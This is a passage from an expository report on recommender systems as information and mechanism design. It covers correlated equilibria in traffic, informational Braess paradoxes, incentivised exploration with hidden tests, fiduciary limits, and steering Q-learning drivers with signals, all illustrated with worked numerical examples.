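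The result needs three conditions. Each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic. The drivers must know how long each road takes to drive at every level of traffic. The travel time on a road must depend only on the traffic on that road and never fall as that traffic rises.

To see why these conditions are enough, let x be a traffic pattern that the recommender sometimes produces, and let N be a Nash pattern.

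1. At the travel times that N produces, no other pattern has a lower total time, because every driver in N is already on a fastest route.
2. Compared with those times, the roads that x uses more heavily than N are no faster under x, and the roads it uses less are no slower. So even at the travel times that x produces, routes chosen in the proportions of N take no longer in total than those of x.
3. Any driver could ignore the recommender and pick a route at random in the proportions of N. If the rule is obedient, this can't save time on average.
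4. Together, steps 2 and 3 allow only an exact tie in every pattern the recommender produces. A tie occurs only if x is itself a Nash pattern.

The bridge example violates the first condition because each of the two drivers makes up half the traffic. This is why private recommendations could raise their payoffs from 4.67 to 5.25.

Carissimo and colleagues doubt that the result describes real traffic. They argue that if it did, route recommendations could not change anyone's route, yet Google Maps and Waze clearly change the routes people take. Their model replaces fully informed drivers with programs that learn by trial and error, and a recommender can lead these programs away from crossing. Human drivers also don't meet the second condition, because they often don't know which roads exist, let alone how congested those roads are today.

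### When more information makes traffic worse

A recommender that knows the roads better than drivers do can affect traffic just by giving them information, though this may not help. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study drivers who know only some of the roads and choose the best route among those they know. They ask whether these drivers can end up worse off after learning about more roads, for example from a navigation app.

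Suppose that at first no drivers in the Braess network know about the crossing link, and that an app then tells a growing share of them about it. Everyone who knows about the link uses it, and the others split evenly between the side routes.

| Share of drivers who know the link | Cost to those who know | Cost to the others | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.505 |
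| 50% | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.625 |
| 100% | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |

The first users of the app gain a lot, and everyone else loses a little. Once half the drivers have it, the users are no better off than they were before the app existed, and as more drivers install it they become worse off. Any driver without the app would still gain from the information it provides, but together the drivers' decisions to install it raise everyone's cost by a third.

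Acemoglu and colleagues determine exactly which networks are immune. Extra information never hurts the drivers who receive it in networks that are "series of linearly independent". In every other network, the paradox occurs for some set of travel times on the roads. All immune networks can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side, but not every network built this way is immune. For example, a choice between two parallel roads is safe, but a network with a crossing link like the one above isn't. The theorem doesn't establish whether the roads of any particular city have travel times that produce the paradox.

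### When withholding information makes traffic better

If drivers can have too much information, a recommender may be able to help them by withholding some. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion to networks with uncertain road conditions and shows that suitable rules for releasing information reduce congestion and raise welfare.

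For example, suppose a main road always takes 60 minutes. A shortcut takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them do. On half of all days, an accident adds 90 minutes to the shortcut.

Drivers average 60 minutes whether an app tells all of them about accidents or none of them. If it tells everyone, all drivers avoid the shortcut on accident days and take 60 minutes on the main road. On clear days the shortcut is faster than the main road until every driver is on it, so they all use it and again take 60 minutes. If the app tells them nothing, a quarter of the drivers use the shortcut every day, because its average time is then 15 + 45 = 60 minutes, the same as on the main road.

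Now suppose the app privately sends a random half of the drivers to the shortcut on clear days, and everyone to the main road on accident days. Drivers who hear "shortcut" know that the day is clear and get through in 30 minutes. Drivers who hear "main road" can't tell whether there was an accident or they were in the other half. They hear it on half of the clear days and on every accident day, so the chance that the shortcut is clear is 1/3. The shortcut would take them 30 minutes if it is clear and 90 if not, or 70 on average, so they do better to stay on the main road.

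The average journey is now 45 minutes on clear days and 60 on accident days, or 52.5 minutes overall. This is the best possible outcome for the group, and it is obedient. No driver is worse off than before, since those on the main road still take 60 minutes.

The recommender can save drivers time only if it knows more than they do and sends its messages privately. If all drivers hear the same announcement, they all hold the same belief about the shortcut. They then either use it until it seems no better than the main road or avoid it altogether. In both cases they average 60 minutes, however vague or precise the announcement is.

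In the example, the app achieves the full saving if at least half the drivers have it. If only a fifth do, the app should send all its users to the shortcut on clear days. Some of the other drivers will also take the shortcut, and the average journey takes 56.1 minutes. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) studies a similar network, with one road prone to incidents, in which some travellers can't receive the signal or choose not to.

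All of this assumes that drivers have correctly worked out how busy each road will be. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* reports a laboratory experiment in which informing all users was counterproductive in the short run. Once users adjusted, informing some or all of them led to more efficient outcomes than informing nobody.

### Public and private recommendations

Private messages aren't always the better choice. In general, it depends on whether each agent gains or loses when others take the same action.

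Bergemann and Morris illustrate this with two firms deciding whether to invest and a government that wants as much investment as possible. Suppose the state is equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm that invests gains 0.4 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. Each firm also gets an extra amount, positive or negative, if both invest. The government tells both firms to invest whenever the state is good. It must then work out how often it can get each firm to invest when the state is bad.

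| Extra payoff if both invest | Both firms always hear the same thing | In a bad state, never more than one hears "invest" |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 56% | 50% |
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| −0.1 | 27% | 30% |

When the firms benefit from each other's investment, the government should make a public announcement. Each firm then knows that the other is investing too, so it tolerates a higher risk that the state is bad. When the firms are hurt by each other's investment, the government does better with private messages. A firm told to invest then doesn't know whether the state is good and the other firm is also investing, or the state is bad and only one firm is investing.

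If the recommender announced both recommendations to the two drivers who each want to cross the bridge first, either driver would dare on hearing that both should yield. Only the Nash equilibria and random choices among them would remain, and these give the two drivers at most 9.33 in total. Announcing both recommendations would also rule out the harmful rule, because each driver would rather yield on hearing that both should dare.

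### Agents who doubt that others will comply

In a correlated equilibrium, each agent is willing to follow its recommendation if everyone else follows theirs. There may also be another equilibrium in which nobody follows. Bergemann and Morris point out that this doesn't matter with a single agent, but that with several agents the theory assumes the designer can choose which equilibrium they play.

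In *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, Farhadi and Chli (2026) examine what happens if the agents settle on the equilibrium with the least cooperation. In one example, three agents each decide whether to act. An agent who acts gains 0.5 if the other two also act, loses 0.25 if only one does, and loses 1 if neither does. A recommender tells all three to act. The recommendation is obedient in the usual sense, since each agent gains by following it if the others do. But if each expects the others not to act, none of them will.

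Farhadi and Chli therefore require *sequential obedience*, a stronger condition from earlier work by Morris and co-authors. The recommender invites agents in some order, and each must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing, even if only those invited earlier accept. In the example, the first agent would lose 1, so the recommendation fails. It also fails if the order is random and secret, because an agent who might be in any of the three positions still loses 0.25 on average.

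The main example is vaccination. Conditions for vaccinating are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Three people don't know which they are, but a health authority does.

| Others who vaccinate | Gain in favourable conditions | Gain in unfavourable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| One | 0.65 | −0.95 |
| Two | 0.90 | −0.90 |

Under ordinary obedience, the authority can recommend vaccination every time. If everyone complies, each person is equally likely to gain or lose 0.9, so nobody has a reason to refuse. But anyone who expects the others to refuse loses 0.3 on average by vaccinating, so the plan can fail.

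Under sequential obedience, the authority must average over a person's possible positions in the order. The gains in favourable conditions add up to 1.95 and the losses in unfavourable ones to 2.85. The authority can therefore invite everyone whenever conditions are favourable, and in 1.95/2.85, or about 68 percent, of the unfavourable cases. This rule achieves 8.05 on Farhadi and Chli's measure of social welfare. Recommending vaccination every time could achieve 9, but achieves 0 if people are cautious.

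The authority can't simply announce these invitations. A person who hears a public call to vaccinate puts the probability of favourable conditions at about 0.6, and would lose 0.17 by being the only one to respond. Sending everyone the same private message wouldn't help either, because the authority invites everyone or nobody, and anyone with an invitation would therefore know that the others had one too.

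The invitations therefore have to differ. For example, the authority could give each person a number by adding their place in the order to a random starting number that it keeps secret. It could send the lowest numbers only when conditions are favourable, so that people who receive them gain by vaccinating whatever the others do. People with slightly higher numbers can then count on those with lower numbers to vaccinate, so they gain by vaccinating too, and so on. This works in theory, but it demands a great deal of reasoning from the recipients.

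A second simulation shows how much the optimistic assumption can matter. Ten firms decide whether to adopt a technology whose value rises with a readiness score between 0 and 1. A rule that satisfies only ordinary obedience recommends adoption whenever the score is above 0.28, but if the firms are cautious, none of them adopts. The robust rule recommends adoption whenever the score is above 0.56, sometimes when it is exactly 0.56, and never when it is lower. Cautious firms follow this rule.

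### Learning which recommendations agents will follow

So far, the recommender has known everyone's payoffs. In practice, a navigation company sees which way drivers turn but not how much they value saving ten minutes. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender that has to learn from such responses. In each round, it announces a rule, draws a combination of actions from it, privately recommends one action to each agent, and observes what they do.

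They consider two models of how agents respond. Under *best response*, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, given the rule and the recommendation. Under their version of *quantal response*, an agent may take the recommended action or any action at least as good, and the more it gains from an alternative, the more often it takes that alternative.

In the game of Chicken, the recommender can learn about a driver's payoffs by observing when the driver disobeys. It tells the driver to yield and varies the probability p that the other driver was also told to yield. If daring instead of yielding gains the driver 1 when the other yields and loses 2 when the other dares, the driver starts to disobey once p reaches 2/3. The recommender can find this threshold to within a thousandth by halving the interval that contains it ten times, and can then infer that the loss is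 about twice the gain.

The recommender can't learn more than such ratios, because a driver would behave the same way if all of the driver's payoffs doubled, or if the driver received a bonus that depended only on the other driver's choice. Alanqary and colleagues treat payoffs that differ only in these respects as equivalent. They prove that under quantal response, a recommender can learn the payoffs up to this equivalence in almost all games where no action is *weakly dominated*, meaning never better than some other action and sometimes worse.

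If agents always best respond, the recommender can't always learn their payoffs from their choices. An agent that always takes its favourite action never reveals how it ranks the others. Alanqary and colleagues construct two games in which one player has four actions and makes the same choices under every possible rule, although the payoffs in the two games aren't equivalent. Agents that make some mistakes therefore reveal more to the recommender than perfectly rational ones. The number of observations the method needs grows exponentially as agents approach perfect rationality.

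The recommender doesn't need to know the payoffs to find recommendations that agents will follow. Alanqary and colleagues' second algorithm keeps track of all the payoffs consistent with its observations so far. It takes a central point of this set as its estimate, computes a correlated equilibrium for that estimate, and recommends actions accordingly. If everyone follows, it keeps the same recommendation rule. If an agent deviates, then under the true payoffs the deviation must be at least as good for that agent as following, although it wasn't an improvement under the estimate. The algorithm discards the payoffs that contradict this and makes a new estimate.

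They measure success by *regret*, the total amount that agents stood to gain by deviating in the ways they did. With n agents, M possible combinations of actions and T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to nM log T under both models of behaviour. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles this bound, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. M is a more serious obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty drivers with two routes each have more than a million combinations.

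Low regret also doesn't show that the recommendations are good for anyone. In chicken, a recommender that settled on the rule worth 3.6 to each driver would have no regret. The method also assumes that, even while the recommender is still experimenting with rules that some agents would rather disobey, every agent expects the others to follow the announced rule. Farhadi and Chli's cautious agents do not trust the others to follow it.

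### Whether people follow such recommendations

Experiments suggest that this lack of trust is real. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) had people play a version of chicken and used private recommendations to try to bring about a correlated equilibrium with payoffs that no mixture of Nash equilibria could give. Participants were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations, but they followed them when they played against robots that always complied, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Their reluctance therefore seems to have come from doubt about what the other player would do, not from concern about that player's earnings.

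Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, varied the quality of the advice. Their participants also played chicken, and received private recommendations drawn from a publicly announced distribution. One distribution was a correlated equilibrium that gave both players more than any even-handed mixture of Nash equilibria could. Another was a correlated equilibrium with lower payoffs than the Nash equilibria. Under a third, payoffs would be high if both players followed their recommendations, but a player who expected the other to follow could sometimes gain by deviating.

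Duffy and Feltovich found that people who received no recommendations played much as the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium predicts. People who received recommendations followed them only if the recommendations came from a correlated equilibrium that paid more than the available Nash equilibria.

At the bridge, people who behaved like this would accept the rule that gives each driver 5. They would ignore a rule that told both drivers to yield every time, as the theory predicts, because each would gain by daring. They would also ignore the rule worth 3.6, although the theory allows it, and so avoid the harm of obeying it. But Duffy and Feltovich's participants knew the distribution of recommendations and could see that it was bad. A driver with a navigation app sees one recommendation at a time and has no announced distribution to compare with what would happen if everyone switched the app off.

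## Recommendations that make agents test unknown options

Agents can also affect each other without meeting. In the restaurant example, no diner wanted to be the first to try the untested restaurant, although the result would have helped everyone who came later. Researchers call the problem of getting agents to make such tests *incentivised exploration*. In the standard model, each agent arrives once, gets a private recommendation, makes a choice and leaves. The recommender sees every result and the agents see none, so the recommender always knows more than the agent it is advising.

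### Hiding a test among good advice

Suppose option A is worth 0.2 or 1, with equal probability, and option B is worth 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. These values are the same for everyone and never change. A is worth 0.6 on average and B 0.5, so the first agent picks A, and the recommender learns what A is worth.

If the recommender publishes this, the second agent tries B only when A is worth 0.2. When A is worth 1, nobody ever tries B, although B has a one-in-four chance of being worth 2 to every later agent.

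Suppose the recommender keeps the result to itself instead. It sends the second agent to B whenever A is worth 0.2, and with probability q when A is worth 1. Following "B" gains the agent 0.3 on average in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so obedience requires

0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5q × 0.5 = 0.15 − 0.25q ≥ 0, which means q ≤ 0.6.

At this limit, the second agent tries B 80 percent of the time instead of 50. Slivkins proves that no other way of releasing the information can do better.

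An agent who goes to B when A is worth 1 loses 0.5 in expectation. The recommender knows this when it recommends B, but the agent doesn't know A's value. On hearing "B", the agent puts the probability that A is worth 1 at 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so A is worth 0.5 on average, the same as B. Following the recommendation is therefore reasonable, though the agent would refuse if it knew that A was worth 1.

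The recommender has more room with the third agent, because B may by now have proved to be worth 2. The third agent hears "B" in three cases:

- A is worth 0.2 and B has proved to be worth 2 (probability 0.125, gain 1.8).
- A is worth 1 and B has proved to be worth 2 (probability 0.075, gain 1).
- A is worth 1 and nobody has tried B yet (probability 0.2, average loss 0.5).

The sum is 0.225 + 0.075 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is positive, so the third agent will test B in every case where the second didn't. From the fourth agent on, everyone gets the better option.

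| Average payoff | Recommender publishes all results | Recommender sends private recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second agent | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Third agent | 0.825 | 0.80 |
| Each later agent | 0.825 | 0.95 |

The second and third agents together get 0.175 less than they would if the recommender published everything, and each later agent gets 0.125 more. The group's total is higher once five agents have arrived.

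Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) introduced this model in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* and found the optimal rule for two options with fixed values. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, adapt the scheme to a case where A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The second agent is told "B" if A turned out to be worth less than 0.799, because A is then worth 0.3995 on average, just under B's average of 0.4. The third agent is told "B" if B is still untested or has proved to be worth 1. This rule needs no random draws. Agents also test B sooner when A is poor, which is when they give up the least by testing it.

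Che and Hörner (2018), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a new product and a continuous flow of users. Their optimal recommender recommends the product to some users before learning whether it is good, a practice they call spamming. It spams very little at first, then more often, and stops once the product seems unlikely enough to be good.

The purchase example shows why the amount of spam can grow. Suppose that by some date the recommender has identified a fraction x of all good products and has no news about any other product. It always says "buy" about a product it knows to be good, and says it to a share s of shoppers when it has no news. Shoppers will follow its advice only if s is at most 0.3x / (0.4 + 0.3x). When x is 0.1, the recommender can spam 7 percent of shoppers, and when x is 0.5 it can spam 27 percent. At the start x is 0, so it can't spam anyone.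 It first needs some information from elsewhere, such as its own research or a few customers who buy without being persuaded.

### When results are noisy

A single meal is weak evidence of a restaurant's quality, so a real recommender needs many results for each option. Choosing between options with noisy results is called the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The usual measure of success is *regret*, which here means the total reward that the best option would have given all the agents, minus the total they received.

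Publishing all past results also works badly here. Slivkins measures rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows that if A looks better than B by 0.1 at first, agents who see all past results never try B with probability at least 0.1. A's apparent lead changes as results come in, but its average over all possible histories stays at 0.1. When somebody first tries B, the lead is zero or negative, so the average can be 0.1 only if there are other histories in which nobody ever tries B. Since the lead can't exceed 1, those histories must have a total probability of at least 0.1. In many cases regret then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

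A planner who could assign options would do much better. One good method alternates between the two options until the evidence clearly favours one, then uses only that one. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of agents, which is the best possible rate in the worst case. If the planner instead fixes the amount of testing in advance, regret grows with the two-thirds power of the number of agents. For a million agents, the square root is a thousand and the two-thirds power is ten thousand.

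Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, found a way to turn any such learning method into one that agents are willing to follow. The method, *hidden exploration*, works like this:

1. The first agents hear "A", until the recommender has enough results that A could have come to look worse than B.
2. For each later agent, the recommender makes a secret random draw. With a small probability ε, it recommends whatever the learning method wants to test next. Otherwise it recommends the option that looks best on the evidence so far.
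3. An agent who hears "B" can't tell which of the two happened. If ε is small enough, the chance that B really looks better outweighs the chance of being used for a test.
4. The learning method runs on the results of its own tests, so it learns as it would if it controlled the agents, only more slowly.

Slivkins gives a value of ε that is always safe. It is one third of the average amount by which B looks better than A, counting cases where B looks worse as zero. In the A/B example, after halving all values to fit the scale from 0 to 1, this gives 0.025. The recommender could use one agent in forty for tests, far fewer than the 60 percent that the exact calculation allowed when A was worth 1. The formula gives such a low value because it has to be safe for any test the learning method might call for.

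Mansour and colleagues prove that their conversion multiplies regret by only a constant factor, so regret still grows with the square root of the number of agents. But Sellke and Slivkins (2020) point out in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* that this constant depends on the agents' prior, can be arbitrarily large even with two options, and in standard cases grows exponentially with the number of options.

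### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins show that the recommender can incur most of this loss only once, at the beginning. They study *Thompson sampling*, a widely used learning method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. A recommendation is therefore evidence that the option is good. Once the method has enough results for every option, this evidence outweighs any preference agents started with, and they do best to follow the recommendation.

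The number of results needed depends on the prior and the number of options, but not on how many agents will arrive. Incentives therefore add a fixed amount to regret instead of multiplying it. If all the options look equally good at first, agents will follow Thompson sampling from the first round. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) extends the main result to agents who choose combinations, such as a route made up of several roads.

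The recommender must fix the length of the initial phase in advance. If it switched to Thompson sampling as soon as it had enough data, agents could infer something about the results from the timing of the switch, and they might stop following its recommendations.

The first results are the slowest to collect, but earlier tests make further ones easier to arrange. Suppose A is worth 0 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 1, while B is as before. Bad news about A is now rare, so the recommender can seldom disguise a test of B as a response to it. When A is worth 1, the recommender can send the second agent to B only one time in 99. If it could do no better with later agents, B would not be certain to have been tested until after the hundredth agent. But each test may reveal that B is worth 2, and a later agent who hears "B" has to allow for that possibility. This lets the recommender test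 more often with each new agent, and B is certain to have been tested after the eleventh. Sellke and Slivkins build their algorithm on this kind of exponential growth.

Even so, firm beliefs make exploration very slow. Suppose agents are as sure about two options as if they had seen M results for each, and one option looks clearly better. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the number of agents needed to try both options even once grows exponentially with M. Agents will test the weaker option only if they can't tell the test from a case where earlier results have made the stronger one look worse. The firmer their beliefs, the longer the run of bad results needed to do that.

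When agents have firm beliefs about only one of two options, the exponential growth depends on the weaker beliefs. A new restaurant competing with a famous one is therefore in a better position, since it matters little how well people know the famous one. With three or more options, the problem returns if agents have firm beliefs about just two of them.

### When no recommendation can get an option tested

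Some options stay untested whatever the recommender does. In the example at the start of this report, restaurant A was known to be worth 0.6 and the untested restaurant B was worth 0.5 on average. Until someone tries B, nobody has any new information about it, so it still looks worth 0.5. No message can make A look worth less than 0.6, so no diner will be the first to try B.

Sellke and Slivkins prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, this is the only obstacle when the options' values are independent. A recommender can get an option tested if and only if every other option has some chance of being worth less than that option's prior average. When this condition fails, the recommender needs to offer something other than information, such as a voucher. A voucher worth slightly more than 0.1 would persuade one diner to try B, and the expected benefit to the next hundred diners was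 20.

Getting agents to test unknown options is harder when the agents differ. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (2019) shows that some kinds of agent may never be willing to take certain actions, and that the recommender may have to explore to find out which actions those are. *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) extends the theory to several agents who arrive together and affect each other's payoffs.

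Hidden exploration also fails if agents can see too much of each other's choices or results. In the A/B example, suppose the third agent sees that the second chose A. The second agent does that only when A is worth 1, so the third learns A's value and refuses to test B. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* notes that the early schemes fail in this way even if each agent sees only the previous agent's choice. It offers a scheme that still works when agents also see the previous agent's result. The scheme adds small payments, whose total can be made arbitrarily low if there are enough users, but it works only if the untested option initially looks better than the familiar one.

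### Using some agents for the benefit of others

In the A/B example, the recommender sometimes sends the second agent to B while knowing that A is worth 1. That agent loses 0.5 in expectation from the test, and each later agent gains 0.25 from it on average. One can object that this treats the second agent as a means of informing everybody else.

One can defend the recommender on grounds of obedience, since the agent knew the rule and still did best by following it. The agent's average payoff is 0.60, the same as if it had chosen A without a recommender, but the recommender could have given it 0.75 by sharing what it knew. If the options are restaurants, the harm is a disappointing meal. Slivkins also lists choosing a doctor or hospital as an application, where it is much harder to justify sending someone to the option the recommender expects to be worse.

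In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) propose a stricter standard, modelled on a trustee's duty. The recommender must never recommend an action that it knows to be worse, in expectation, than what the agent would get by acting alone. Their algorithm meets this standard, gives agents reason to follow its recommendations, and, when there are many agents, comes as close to the optimum as the standard allows.

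The standard rules out the test in the A/B example. An agent acting alone would choose A. When A is worth 1, the recommender therefore cannot send anyone to B, so q must be 0. The second agent then gets 0.75, but every agent from the fourth on gets 0.825 instead of 0.95.

Having more options can allow testing, because the standard applies *ex ante*, to the average over the recommender's own random choice. Suppose A is worth 1 and the recommender has discovered a third option, C, worth 1.5. It can send an agent to B or C with equal probability, since the average of 0.5 and 1.5 is 1, which is what the agent would have got by choosing alone. An agent sent to B gets less than A would have given. The standard therefore limits the risk that the recommender may impose on each agent, but doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

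Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, have the recommender show each agent the choices and results of some earlier agents. The agent then draws its own conclusions. The recommender decides in advance whose results each agent will see, so it can't look at the results first and leave out the unwelcome ones.

The design starts with separate "focus groups", whose members don't see other groups' results, and relies on chance to make some groups explore. Suppose option A disappoints 40 percent of the people who try it, and a group switches to option B if its first three members are all disappointed. This happens in 6.4 percent of groups on average, so with 50 groups there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one tries B. Later agents see the combined results of many groups. Immorlica and colleagues show that a more elaborate version,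 with overlapping sets of data, achieves the best possible growth rate of regret.

Nobody in this scheme has to trust an unexplained recommendation, which removes part of the objection. The scheme still disadvantages the early groups, because the recommender withholds data that would have helped them. It also works only if results are noisy. In the A/B example, a single result reveals A's exact value, so an agent who sees one knows whether A is worth 1, and an agent who sees none picks A anyway. As a result, nobody tries B when A is worth 1, just as if the recommender had published everything.

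### Agents without a shared prior

Except for the disclosure scheme, these methods assume that the agents and the recommender share one prior and that the recommender knows everything the agents know. Chakarov and colleagues examine what is still possible without these assumptions. In their model, agents may know only that the truth follows one of several possible priors. The researchers call an option reasonable if no other option is at least as good under every prior and better under at least one.

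They compare compliant agents, who follow any recommendation that is reasonable for them, with independent agents, who may pick any reasonable option, whatever the recommender prefers. For each kind, they ask whether the recommender can make the average regret per agent shrink towards zero.

| Example | Compliant agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two options; the agents don't know which of them has a 90 percent chance of being worth 1 and which has 10 percent | yes | yes |
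| Two possible priors and a third option that is middling under both | yes | no |
| One shared prior, but half of the agents secretly see all past results | no | yes |
| One shared prior, and all agents see all past results | no | no |

In the second row, option 1 is worth 0 and option 2 is worth 0.5 under one prior, and these values are swapped under the other. Under both priors, option 3 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 0.55. Compliant agents will try option 3 and, if it turns out to be worth 0.25, option 1, which reveals the right prior. Independent agents may all choose option 3 forever. Even an agent who knows that it is worth only 0.25 can reasonably keep choosing it, because either alternative might be worth 0. Each agent then gets 0.125 less on average than the best option would give, and no message from the recommender can prevent this loss.

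In the third row, the recommender succeeds only with the agents it controls less, which seems backwards. The example has the same A and B as the three-agent scheme of Chakarov and colleagues described earlier. When A is worth more than 0.4, an agent who has seen the results won't try B. The first column requires a recommendation that is right for everyone, and the recommender can't tell who has seen the results, so it can't recommend B. If it accepts that some agents will refuse, it can keep suggesting B from time to time until someone who hasn't seen the results tries it.

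Each "yes" shows only that exploration succeeds in that example. Chakarov and colleagues leave open which kinds of outside information allow it in general.

Small frictions can also stop exploration, even with a shared prior. Suppose agents don't switch for an expected gain of less than 0.1. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.45 or 0.525. An agent who responds to any gain starts with option 1, and if it is worth 0, the next agent tries option 2. But the averages are 0.5 and 0.4875, so agents who ignore small gains may all start with option 2 and stay there. The recommender then never learns whether option 1 is worth 1, so it has no information that would persuade them to switch. Half the time option 1 is worth 1, and each agent misses about half a point by not trying it.

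## Steering agents that learn by trial and error

Most of the results so far assume that the agent knows the recommender's rule. An agent that doesn't know it can still learn from experience by tracking how well each action has turned out after each recommendation. The recommender can then influence the agent by affecting which experiences it has, even if the recommendations carry no information.

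### A table with one row per recommendation

A *Q-learner* is a program that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation and mostly picks the highest. It stores these estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. After acting, it adjusts only the entry it used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is the learning rate. The full method also counts the estimated value of the next situation, but the main experiment below leaves this out. With a small probability ε, the learner picks an action at random, so it sometimes retries actions it rates poorly.

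Carissimo and colleagues model drivers as Q-learners in the Braess network, where every trip takes 2 if everyone crosses and 1.5 if half the drivers take each side route. Each driver sees only the recommendation before choosing a route, so the recommender chooses which row of the Q-table the driver consults and updates. Nothing in the program favours the recommended route. The recommendations can be arbitrary signals, such as colours, and there can be more of them than routes.

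Suppose a driver has these estimates of travel times, and α is 0.1.

| Signal | Up | Down | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Blue | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.70 |

The driver crosses on either signal. If 90 percent of drivers are crossing today, crossing takes 1.9. On blue, the driver's estimate for crossing would rise to 1.72, which is still the lowest in the row. On green, it would rise to 1.54, and "up" would become the lowest. The recommender therefore shows green today, and from tomorrow it can send this driver up by showing green again.

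If the recommender does this to enough drivers, traffic approaches the even split and crossing takes only about 1. But the driver's entry for crossing on green stays at 1.54, because a Q-learner updates only the entry for the action it took. One experimental crossing would lower the entry to about 1.49 and make crossing look best again. The recommender would then need another signal on which the driver still goes up.

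### What the recommender can reach

Carissimo and colleagues call an action *reachable* if it has the best estimate in at least one row. In the table above, only crossing is reachable at first. The *steering potential* is the share of all combinations of actions that the recommender can bring about by choosing signals. If two drivers each have two reachable routes out of three, the recommender can produce 4 of the 9 combinations, so the steering potential is 4/9.

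Their first theorem is that adding a signal never makes a reachable action unreachable, because the existing rows don't change. The second is that every action becomes reachable as the number of signals grows without limit, provided that each action has some fixed chance of being the best entry in each new row. If that chance is one third and the rows are independent, the probability that a given route is not the best entry in any row is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, with three signals and under 2 percent with ten.

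Both theorems describe the table at a single moment, so they don't guarantee that a route stays reachable after the driver acts and updates an estimate. In the Braess network, crossing is never slower than a side route, so experience tends to make crossing the best entry in every row. The recommender has to use its useful rows before this happens, or keep repairing them.

The recommender also has to vary its signals. If each driver's signal stays the same every day, each driver uses only one row and behaves exactly as if there were no recommender, even if different drivers hear different signals.

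A simpler network, with two side routes and no crossing link, shows how little variation may be enough. The 100 learners start by estimating that each route takes 1.5, whether they hear "up" or "down", and they break ties by going up. Without a recommender, they all go up and find that it takes 2, then all switch to down and find the same. They keep moving together except when they explore.

Suppose the recommender tells everyone "up" on the first day. They all go up, and the entry for going up on hearing "up" gets slightly worse. After that, a learner who hears "up" goes down, while one who hears "down" still goes up because of the tie. From the second day on, the recommender says "up" to half of them and "down" to the rest. Apart from occasional exploration, every trip then takes 1.5.

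### The algorithm and the experiment

Finding the best sequence of signals is impractical. With 3 signals and 100 learners, the recommender has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to assign signals in each round, and each assignment affects all later rounds. Carissimo and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. In the version for three routes and three signals, the recommender does the following each round:

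1. It reads every learner's table to find out which routes it can get that learner to take.
2. It sends as many learners as possible up or down, aiming for an even split, and chooses the signals that will most improve their estimates for those routes.
3. It can't prevent the remaining learners from crossing, so it shows each of them the signal that will most worsen their estimate for crossing.

The version for more signals also estimates the reward on each route and gives priority to routes that are furthest short of their target.

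In the main experiment, Carissimo and colleagues varied the number of learners from 100 to 900 and the number of signals from 3 to 93. They ran every setting 40 times, with 10,000 steps in each run. They reduced ε to zero during each run, so the learners eventually stopped exploring. For comparison, they also ran the learners with random signals and with no signals.

Averaged over the whole run, the heuristic produced shorter travel times than either alternative for every number of learners. Random signals did worst, and with 3 random signals, all the learners ended up crossing. Without signals, the learners ended between the worst and best outcomes, because Q-learners in this network don't fully settle on crossing. With 3 signals, the heuristic ended with about the same travel times as no signals, but reached them slightly sooner. With 93 signals, it came very close to the optimum.

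The good result therefore required many more signals than routes. It also left every driver with a reason to disobey, because crossing at the optimum would have cut a driver's travel time from 1.5 to about 1. The drivers didn't discover this because their estimates for crossing were out of date and they had stopped exploring.

Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that their recommender is "omniscient", because it knows every learner's table and the best outcome for the group. A navigation company, by contrast, sees only which way drivers turn. They argue that real recommenders also build models of their users, and that perfect knowledge gives an upper limit on what such a recommender could do. In the main experiment, the recommender's predictions were wrong only when a learner explored, and those errors disappeared by the end.

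They also warn that the recommender could pursue any other target in the same way. The owner of a café on the upper route could choose "everyone goes up" as the target, although every trip would then take 2. The experiments test only the target that is best for the drivers, so they don't show how easily the café owner would succeed. But the theorems about reachable actions apply to both targets, and the method has no safeguard against a target that is bad for the drivers.

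### Recommendation alignment

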